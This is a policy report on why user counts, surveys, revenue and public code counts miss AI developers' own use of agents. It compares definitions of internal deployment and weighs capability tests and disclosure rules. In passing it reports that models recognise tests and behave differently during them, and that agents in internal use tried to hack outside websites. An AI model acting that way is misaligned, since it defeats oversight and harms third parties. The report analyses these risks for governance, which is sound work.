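# Why adoption measures miss AI developers' own use of agents, and what could replace them

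## Agents inside AI companies and the use of adoption as a warning sign

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or other agents. Most agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, carries out the command the model writes in reply (open this file, run that test) and returns the result as text, from which the model writes its next command. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is done or a person stops it. Early chatbots lacked this cycle. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its staff used to ask a chatbot for short pieces of code and paste them into a text editor. From 2025 they let agents write and edit whole files,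 and agents now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell agents to the public and also use them internally. Writers on AI policy call these companies developers, so in this report the word refers to a firm, not a programmer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work inside the company at any one time in August 2026.

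### What the agents do

Much of this work is AI research and development, or AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means AI doing any part of this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a company leaving all four stages to teams of AI agents.

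The coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers mainly produce code. *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the agents' output by type of work, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with marked rises in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the long computations that turn data into a model. Large runs fail in messy ways, so someone has to notice problems and intervene while the runs are still going. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

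In one case of such troubleshooting that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. The company chose the case to illustrate its most open-ended class of task, in which it reports that Claude had a success rate of 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so that figure is less reliable than it looks.

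Agents also launch their own experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The score ran from 0%, matching the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

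Agents also direct other agents. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he manages tens of thousands, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Nobody can type instructions to that many agents, but an agent with a large job can start others, which OpenAI calls subagents, to work on the pieces. The person in charge then sees only part of what the subagents do.

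Agents have also spread beyond the laboratories. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe agents moving through the company's chat channels and calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

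### Which uses count as internal

Internal use is a developer's use of AI systems in its own work, whether or not the same model is also on sale. Laws and papers often use the term "internal deployment" instead, but its meaning varies between papers.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. The definition is narrow because Stix and colleagues worry most about systems that outsiders can't see. They expect the next generation of internal systems to be more capable than anything on the market, in which case nobody outside a company could infer from its public products what was happening inside.

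*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that a developer gives privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples include AI R&D, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. The definition doesn't require that the model be used exclusively inside the company, so it also covers models that customers can buy. Outsiders want to know how much freedom the agents have, what controls stop them from doing damage and how much of the research they carry out, and knowing whether a model is on sale doesn't answer those questions. The paper uses a separate term, "unreleased model", for one that staff can use and the public cannot. These models pose a further problem because outsiders struggle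 to judge how capable the best of them are or what someone could do with a stolen one.

Claude Code shows why the choice of definition matters. Anthropic sells it, and Anthropic's engineers use it to build the next Claude. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people to learn how people use the tool, and Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and examined internal usage data to learn how its staff use it. If one of those engineers uses Claude Code with a Claude model that is already on sale to rewrite part of the software that will train its successor, Charnock and colleagues would count this as internal deployment. It would not count under the narrow definition, because customers have the same model. If the engineer does the same work with an unreleased model, it counts under both definitions until the model launches, and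 then no longer counts under the narrow one, even though the work is the same.

Real releases are even harder to classify. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and how the company announced the model on 7 April and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. On a strict reading, the model was no longer exclusive to its developer from 7 April, though hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use it.

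Kwon and Casper run into the same difficulty, since their opening example of internal use is Claude Code with access to a company's private code. The narrow definition can still work if it counts systems rather than models. Stix and colleagues treat prompts and attached databases as parts of a system, so a Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private files could be a different system from the one that customers buy. But then someone must decide how much a system has to change before it counts as a new one, and only the developer knows the details of how its systems are set up.

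Delaney and colleagues draw a line between these positions. They include unreleased models, and they include released ones when staff use them with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Applied to four cases, the definitions come out like this:

| Use by a developer's staff | Stix and colleagues; Kwon and Casper | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
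| Unreleased model writes training code | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Released model, with special access, writes training code | Arguable | Counts | Counts |
| Released model, on the same terms as customers, analyses experiments | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Unreleased model only drafts sales contracts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

The definition by privileged task is the best of these for counting agents, because it depends on the work an agent does, not on whether the model is for sale. Its weakness is the case in the last row. This weakness is probably minor, because Charnock and colleagues think it very likely that a developer will use any model it keeps to itself for privileged tasks. The narrow definition is better for measuring how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

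### Why adoption makes an attractive trigger

A trigger is a reading, fixed in advance, that obliges a company or a government to act. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then confined Astra to research environments with higher security, and over the following week the computing it gave to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Fixing the reading beforehand matters because, by the time a model may be dangerous, the company has already committed money and staff to it, which makes it a bad time to start arguing about what counts as dangerous.

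That trigger was based on what a model could do, but a trigger can also be based on an adoption measure, which is any figure for how widely customers or the public use agents, such as user counts, surveys, revenue, or agent activity that outsiders can see. The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions provides such figures, as does Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), which samples chat conversations and traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, in enough detail to show patterns by the hour. Chan and colleagues cite a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 47% of respondents used AI tools daily in 2025.

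Adoption figures can serve as a warning sign because harm depends partly on how many agents are in use. If one agent session in a million ends in a damaging act, such as the deletion of a company's records, then 10,000 sessions a day would produce about one such act every hundred days. At 100 million sessions a day, there would be about a hundred every day, even if the agents themselves had not changed. A government that tracked the number of sessions would know that it needed more investigators or stricter rules well before the hundredth case reached the courts. But this calculation treats all sessions as equally risky, when an agent that can alter training code could do more harm than one that writes advertising copy.

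Use is also easier to observe than danger. Kwon and Casper list the signals available without anyone's permission once a product is on the market: user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Danger produces few signals until something goes wrong. Testers can look for bad intentions in a model, but models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them. Pistillo and colleagues point to recent cases in which standard evaluations could not distinguish production models from ones researchers had trained to misbehave. Counting users doesn't require a theory of the model's intentions. Vendors and pollsters already collect such counts for commercial reasons, so a government could adopt them cheaply and the public could check them against one another.

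### The two main substitutes

Capability tests are one of two alternatives to adoption measures. They measure what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. In SWE-bench, a standard programming test, a model receives an open-source program and a real bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own checks. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude must make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

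Such results are available early, sometimes before a model has any users. Because they measure potential, Chan and colleagues class them as leading indicators of whether AI R&D could be automated, and list separate measures of how far it has been. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also point out a limit of outside testing in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Independent evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before release, they write, but the risk also depends on how a developer uses and governs the model internally.

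The other instrument is the internal-use report, a public or confidential statement in which a developer describes how it uses its own models, the risks, and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list questions that a report could cover, including which tasks the models perform, whether they usually run for seconds or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. They propose that developers report at every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators. OpenAI's account of its researchers' agents is a voluntary report of roughly this kind, and in it the company says that it and its competitors should be required to track their progress in public. One difficulty is that the developer is describing itself, and Charnock and colleagues admit that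 outsiders may find the contents hard to verify.

People who want early warning disagree about where to look for it, and they hold four main views. Critics of adoption measures say these miss the earliest use of the strongest agents, which happens inside AI developers, so a trigger based on them would go off late. Defenders of outside evidence reply that new models and their effects become public soon enough for others to react. Advocates of capability tests would base action on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Advocates of compulsory reporting want the law to make developers disclose their internal use, because only developers have the records.

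## Why adoption measures miss a developer's own agents

Critics argue that developers give a new model to their own staff to help build the next one before selling it, if they sell it at all. This internal use worries critics most because a fault or sabotage could pass into later systems, and because faster research leaves everyone else less time to react. Adoption measures can stay flat while internal use grows quickly, and would rise only once similar agents had spread through the market.

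An adoption measure counts an AI developer's own agents only if an agent working in a private codebase on a staff account causes the event that raises the figure. This has to be checked separately for each measure. A measure can miss these agents even if its published figures are correct and nobody is hiding anything.

### What makes each figure rise

A user count is the number of people or accounts that use a product at least once in some period, usually a week or four weeks. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's agent, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million by mid-October. An OpenAI engineer adds at most one to either figure, whether that engineer runs one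 agent or two hundred. The two figures don't give a growth rate, because the later one covers both products and the earlier one covers only Codex.

Surveys ask people or companies whether they use agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. That percentage rises when a company's answer changes from no to yes. An AI developer has been answering yes for some time, so an increase in its use of agents wouldn't change the percentage, and it would be only one company in 1,993 if McKinsey reached it at all. A survey could ask how much work the agents do, but it would still have to give special weight to three or four companies, whereas a normal business survey tries to represent all companies.

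Surveys that draw on usage records have a different limit. In 2026 Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of what they did with Claude, sampling at most 20 random sessions per person. This is sensible for a study of people's habits, but it gives somebody with 20,000 sessions the same weight as somebody with 20.

Vendors' usage reports come closer to measuring the work itself, but most of their results are percentages. Anthropic reports in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index that 17% of conversations in its chat and office products produced an explanation and 15% a document or report. If the number of conversations doubled and the mix stayed the same, neither percentage would change. Besides chat and business traffic, the June edition samples Claude Code and an agent for office work called Cowork, but Anthropic doesn't state in the main text whether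 the sample includes its own staff. For an earlier edition, it described the sources as business customers and users of its chat website.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. It leaves out sessions that a script starts with a single instruction and those in which another program runs Claude Code as a component. Anthropic calls this omitted use "a substantial share of activity" and says that measuring it is a priority for later work. A company with tens of thousands of agents can't have a person typing to each of them, so the study probably omits much of that company's use, and much of the heaviest customers' use too.

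Revenue rises when a customer pays. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, passes on figures from the *Financial Times*: Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion. The same post describes an index by the payments company Ramp, which uses the billing data of 70,000 businesses to estimate which models they buy. Staff use adds nothing to any of these numbers, because a company doesn't earn money by using its own product. It could even lower them, if the staff's agents take up computing that customers would have paid for. (Costs are another matter, and some defenders of outside evidence look to securities filings and estimates of computing for that reason.)

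Revenue also mostly reflects use of the models that customers find worth the price, which may not be the most capable. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models by businesses that use Ramp, while the more capable but expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8.0%. Willison reads this as support for the idea that Fable's price put customers off. Anthropic's researchers don't pay the customer price, so a model with a small share of sales could still do a great deal of the company's research.

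Another measure uses public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their files. Many agents sign their work there, so an outsider can count the signed commits (saved changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million of these by 24 August 2026, 77% of them from Claude Code. Pull requests with Claude Code's mark rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 514,000 a week in August.

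This count rises only when the project is public and the agent signs its work. Developers keep the code that trains their models private, so the count misses any work agents do on it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. Almost none of that code would appear in a public count, except changes to projects that Anthropic publishes.

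Signing is patchy even in public projects. Codex leaves no mark when a programmer runs it from the command line, and neither does Google's Gemini tool unless the user sets it to sign. The coding company Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then about a million commits a month that spring, mainly because it changed how it labelled its work. Amplifying treats all its counts as minimums. The counts can also miss paying customers. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, has 4.7 million paid seats, yet its marked pull requests fell from 45,000 a week in December to about 14,000 in August. Amplifying points out that GitHub sells Copilot to companies whose projects are private.

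Finally, catalogues of agents miss developers' internal use. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and indexed the 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. An unreleased agent inside OpenAI or Anthropic could meet most of those criteria. It could plan over many steps, choose its own tools and alter files with little supervision, and the company's size would satisfy the test of impact, for which a valuation of $1 billion is enough. But the index also requires that the public can use the agent, which "excludes company-internal products or limited pre-releases". An agent built on Claude Mythos Preview would therefore have been excluded even after Anthropic announced the model, because only selected partners had access. Claude Code is in the index, but it would be a single entry whether Anthropic's staff ran a hundred copies or 30,000. The index was meant to examine the most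 widely used products in depth, and it becomes misleading only if a government treats it as a census.

### Exclusion and dilution

The failures so far are of two kinds, and the remedies for them differ.

Adoption measures exclude a model that only the developer's staff can use, because it has no customers, sales or product listing. For the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement, every adoption figure for the model was zero, and would have been whether ten employees used it or all of them did. When a developer releases such a model, its adoption curve starts on the release date, so someone who had only the curve would conclude that the model began to matter that day.

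In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information". Others mentioned pressures toward openness, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting about new capabilities. Twenty forecasts are thin evidence about what companies will do, but the interviews also raise the possibility that a company will sell a weaker version and keep the full one internal. People might then mistake growing adoption of the weaker version for adoption of the best agents.

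Dilution happens when staff use a product that is also on sale. The vendor's totals may well include their work, but a developer has thousands of employees and millions of customers, so even a very large change among employees changes the total only slightly.

In principle, a company can easily fix dilution by reporting its staff's use separately, since it already knows which accounts are theirs. Counting customers more carefully, more often or in finer categories won't fix exclusion, because a model with no customers won't appear in the count. Either the company has to report that model's use directly, or somebody has to measure something other than adoption.

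### OpenAI's staff compared with its customers

OpenAI has reported its own workers' use on a separate line for one product, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex and ChatGPT users: people with personal accounts, free or paid; members of organisations with business accounts; and OpenAI's own workers. Among people in each group who used either product in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, it measures the share who used Codex at least once and the share of output tokens (the tokens the models wrote) that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. Two more comparisons, for a single week in June, cover only Codex users.

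| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill", a reusable set of instructions | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows show how badly a count of people can describe the amount of work. Among personal accounts, fewer than one user in a hundred used Codex, but they generated 16.5% of the group's output with it. On average, each of them got more than 16 times as much text from Codex alone as the average account got from both products. Averaging across people has the same problem in business accounts. The average engineer with a business account got 26.8% of their output from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers'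 combined output, because heavy users get far more output than the rest.

Use is heavier still among OpenAI's own staff. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had five or more agents working at the same moment. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, and the top 1% recently averaged about 71 hours a day, summed across agents running in parallel. Personal accounts presumably far outnumber the other groups, so a single pooled percentage of users would have been close to the under-1% figure and would have hidden the staff's heavy use.

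Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organisation. Its workers know the models unusually well and have no usage limits, management encourages them to use the models, and much of their work is close to the systems OpenAI builds. This matters to anyone using the staff column to forecast adoption at, say, an insurance company, but less to critics of adoption measures, who want to know what happens inside AI developers.

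The study also reports that use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked quite similar to use in outside organisations in June 2026, with engineers relying on agents and other departments lagging behind. A trigger set at the level that business customers reached in June would therefore have gone off roughly half a year or more after OpenAI's staff reached it. The comparison is loose and covers only one company and one product.

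OpenAI employs or pays every author, and outsiders can't check the figures, though only OpenAI had the records to produce them. A bigger limitation here is that the main comparisons are shares and indexed growth, not totals. The paper shows that staff use Codex for nearly everything, but not what fraction of all Codex work is theirs, which one would need to know to measure dilution. It also covers only two products, so it leaves out anything staff do through other internal tools. The authors conclude that the usual counts of active users, chats and messages "may become less informative" as agents spread, and suggest tracking the difficulty of the tasks people hand over, how long agents run and how many run at once. Those would be better measures of agents' work, but they would still need to report staff use separately.

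### A worked example

Suppose 5 million customers, about as many as Codex had in June 2026, each get 1 unit of agent work a day from a product, and the developer's 5,000 staff each get 10. The figures other than the customer count are invented. Customers account for 5,000,000 units a day and staff for 50,000, so the staff share is 1%. If staff use then rises 50-fold and customer use stays the same, staff account for 2,500,000 of 7,500,000 units, or 33%.

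| Published figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users, staff included | 5,005,000 | 5,005,000 |
| Companies that tell a survey they use agents | No change | No change |
| Work of the median user, in units a day | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue from customers | No change | No change |
| Signed changes in public projects | No change | No change |
| Released agents in a catalogue | 1 | 1 |
| Total agent work, staff included, in units a day | 5,050,000 | 7,500,000 (up 49%) |
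| Staff share of agent work | 1% | 33% |

Most of the figures that outsiders can normally get do not change at all. The total rises by 49%, if the company publishes one and includes its staff, but an obvious innocent explanation is that each customer is using agents about 50% more. Only the staff share reveals the change. If a government had set its trigger at a doubling of total agent work, the trigger would not have been reached, because staff use would have to rise 102-fold before the total doubled.

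Growth among customers makes the change even harder to see. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. If customers' use in the example also grew fivefold, the total would be 5.0 times its old level without the surge among staff and 5.4 times with it. Nobody could detect the surge from the total without knowing how fast customers' use had grown.

Suppose that the staff move all their work to an unreleased model and their use rises 50-fold, but the published total covers only the product on sale. That total would fall by 1%, from 5,050,000 to 5,000,000, despite the increase in the developer's own use.

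A 50-fold rise has already happened for some people, but a uniform rise of that size across the staff is at the high end. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. With a 10-fold rise, the total in the example would go up by 9% and the staff share would reach 9%, a smaller change that would be even harder to notice from outside. Token counts also overstate the growth in work, because part of the increase came from people switching from chatbots to agents, which write much more on the way to an answer.

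Defenders of adoption measures could fairly criticize the example for treating the staff's units as the ones to worry about. If the danger is fraud, or agents that delete customers' files, a unit of work is about equally risky wherever it happens, so a total that is 49% higher means about 49% more risk. The staff share matters if work on the next model carries risks of its own, and the objection to adoption measures is strong only for those risks.

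### Products give off signals that internal systems don't

Kwon and Casper go beyond the counting problem and claim that putting a system on the market produces evidence whether or not the company cooperates, while using it internally produces none.

All the signals they list, from users' reports to competitors' scrutiny, depend on outsiders having access. A customer can complain in public when an agent deletes their files, but an employee tells a colleague. A university researcher can test a product for the price of a subscription, and a rival can buy it to see how good it is, but neither can do this with an unreleased model. They write that information about internal systems reaches outsiders only when companies choose to disclose it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial plans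 before they test on people.

They add that internal systems have no releases to signal when an outsider should look. A product comes in versions, since customers need it to stay stable between releases. A company can retrain its internal system on its own code one week, connect it to other systems the next, and later split it into several variants, all without anything resembling a launch. What an outsider learned about the system in January may not hold in March. Governments also face a circular problem. An official with the power to demand records must already know which company and which system to ask about, and can learn this from the market only when the system is on sale.

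In their view, outside scrutiny therefore always comes late. Developers use internal systems to speed up research, which shapes what they later sell. By the time the public sees a product, the company made the choices behind it some time ago.

Taken literally, "no such signals" is too strong. Kwon and Casper's own evidence includes public remarks by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about how much code AI writes and when they expect to have an automated researcher. Accidents can also become public. Pistillo and colleagues refer to incidents in 2026, after Kwon and Casper wrote, in which agents in internal use tried to hack government websites and other companies. Victims of such attacks notice them, but routine use has no victims and gives outsiders no reason to look, so the claim holds up much better there.

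The companies' own announcements also don't fill the gap for someone who wants a trigger, because a trigger needs a figure that comes out on a known date and means the same thing each time. Pistillo and colleagues describe these disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics. OpenAI publishes days of agent work per researcher and Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated its research, and neither can be converted into the other. The reports that accompany new models cover one model at the time of its public release and don't describe how a company organises its research. A company that decides when to publish and what to measure can leave out the months in which its internal use grew fastest.

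## The case that outside evidence is good enough

Defenders of outside evidence can accept that adoption figures miss most of what developers' own staff do with agents, but they dispute that governments therefore need to see inside the companies. Some think internal use matters little until its products spread. Others think outsiders learn about it soon enough, through releases or the traces large companies leave in public records.

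### Effects on society come with diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have done most to develop the view that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. They set it out in a 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, and continue it in a newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They hold that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it rather than when a company develops it. Several slow steps lie between a better model and a large effect on society, and at each step companies, professions and governments can change the outcome. They would therefore concentrate on the later steps and worry less about how fast models improve.

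Narayanan describes four steps in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML. A model improves, a company builds a product on it, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations eventually reorganise around it. He expects the last step to take decades and thinks it hasn't really started even in software engineering. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The gains came after they realised they could send electricity wherever a machine needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years.

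On this view, adoption is the right thing to measure if it is measured strictly. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

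This is a good argument for using adoption figures to track unemployment or careless uses of AI in hospitals, but it is much weaker for the risks of internal use. A developer that puts 30,000 agents to work has deployed them in any ordinary sense of the word, so the principle that risks arise on deployment applies to internal use too. Obstacles that slow down benefits, such as drug trials, also don't slow down every harm, since an agent can break into another company's computers without anyone's approval.

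Slow diffusion also makes adoption figures a worse guide to developers' own use of agents. If customers need decades to reorganise around agents and a developer's staff need months, customers' use will reflect the staff's use less each year. The figure of under 1% for thinking models did not show how much OpenAI's researchers were using them.

### What the diffusion view implies about automated AI research

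Critics worry most about agents speeding up AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's power mostly lie outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them. Medical treatments, for example, need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successor, would follow the usual pattern.

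They also doubt that agents can do the whole job yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. The agent had six days for each question, with open web access, computing for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

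The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. They proposed research directions similar to the real authors', then dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

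Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The limited choice of models is a bigger problem for anyone seeking reassurance. Newer models were already available when the paper appeared in August 2026 (the team plans to try Opus 5 and Fable 5), and outsiders can't run this test on unreleased models.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws out the implication with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If agents take over a fraction p of research work and do it s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

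1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose s is 100. If agents take over half of the work, research goes about twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. If they take over 90%, it goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. So the reassurance depends on p staying well below 1, and no adoption measure contains any information about p.

Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about measurement. Companies could automate nearly all of AI R&D and still have to wait for one human task, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that last task might speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. In the formula, going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but makes research more than five times faster.

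Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, and in the talk Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Someone who accepts the rest of their argument would still want early warning of that event, which would happen inside a developer. For their own early warning, they are expanding a set of agent benchmarks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, rather than relying on adoption. The benchmarks are meant to detect when agents cross the capability thresholds that large effects would require.

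### Competition and the timing of releases

Outsiders may not need to see inside AI developers if developers release new models after only a short delay, and competition is a reason to expect that. A developer that withholds its best model earns nothing from selling it while rivals sell theirs, and developers need the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Sacra, an investment research site, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion in October 2026, so the commitments equal about ten years of sales at that rate.

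A developer's revenue also suffers when its models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. On this argument, adoption figures do reflect developers' own use of agents, but with a delay, because customers will soon be using whatever the staff use now.

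But Anthropic's filing also contains a reason to doubt this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes this has a competitive reason to give its best model to its own researchers first, along with computing power it could have sold. Competition therefore encourages both early release and heavier internal use, and the pressure toward internal use should grow as agents get better at research. In the interview study mentioned earlier, more researchers expected companies to keep such models internal than expected public release.

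Agent use can also change a lot during a short delay, such as the six weeks Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement. At the pace of the 56-fold rise among OpenAI's researchers, the median researcher's output tokens would more than double in six weeks. These are different companies, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much outsiders could miss in that time.

### Staff as the first customers

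Another reason not to worry is that developers' own use of agents may preview how others will use them. Johnston and colleagues, economists at OpenAI, treat the company's workers as a view of what agent use may look like elsewhere once few obstacles to adoption remain. Wilmers and colleagues call Anthropic a possible "leading indicator" for the whole economy. If staff are simply early customers, everyone else will come to use agents the same way later, more gradually and in public.

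It is plausible that outside evidence is good enough for office work. As agents spread through Anthropic, each salesperson closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. Hiring managers came to care more about judgement and autonomy than about technical expertise. An insurer could well change in the same way, but it doesn't train models like Claude. Johnston and colleagues take the large differences between groups of users as a sign that adoption depends on context, such as access to files, management's expectations and the systems for reviewing work. Even if law firms caught up completely with OpenAI's legal department, that wouldn't show how agents are handling OpenAI's training runs.

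The inference also works in only one direction. Someone who knows how a developer's staff work today can make a fair guess about how its customers will work next year, but can't work back from the customers' figures to the staff without knowing how far ahead the staff are. Johnston and colleagues could compare the two groups because OpenAI gave them both sets of records.

### Traces in public records

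Running agents takes chips and money, so heavy internal use should leave evidence that outsiders can find. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI R&D automation and its effects, and name two that third parties could start estimating from public sources: how a developer divides its computing between activities, and how many researchers it employs. Outsiders can also compare a developer's revenue with its spending on computing, read its published research, and search its and its business partners' securities filings.

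| Trace | How late it arrives | Who chooses to publish it | Does it separate agents' work from other computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated division of computing | Probably months, since estimates depend on spending figures | Outside researchers, if companies or the press have released the spending | No |
| Number of researchers | Weeks for job adverts and online profiles; unknown for any effect of agents | Employees and the company | No |
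| Revenue compared with computing | About a month for recent revenue figures | Companies, or people who leak to the press | No |
| Published research | Whenever the company likes | The company | Yes, for the project in question |
| Partner's securities filing | Whenever the partner has to file | The partner | No |
| Developer's own securities filing | About four weeks after the quarter, if it is selling shares | The law sets a minimum and the company adds to it | Partly, for code |

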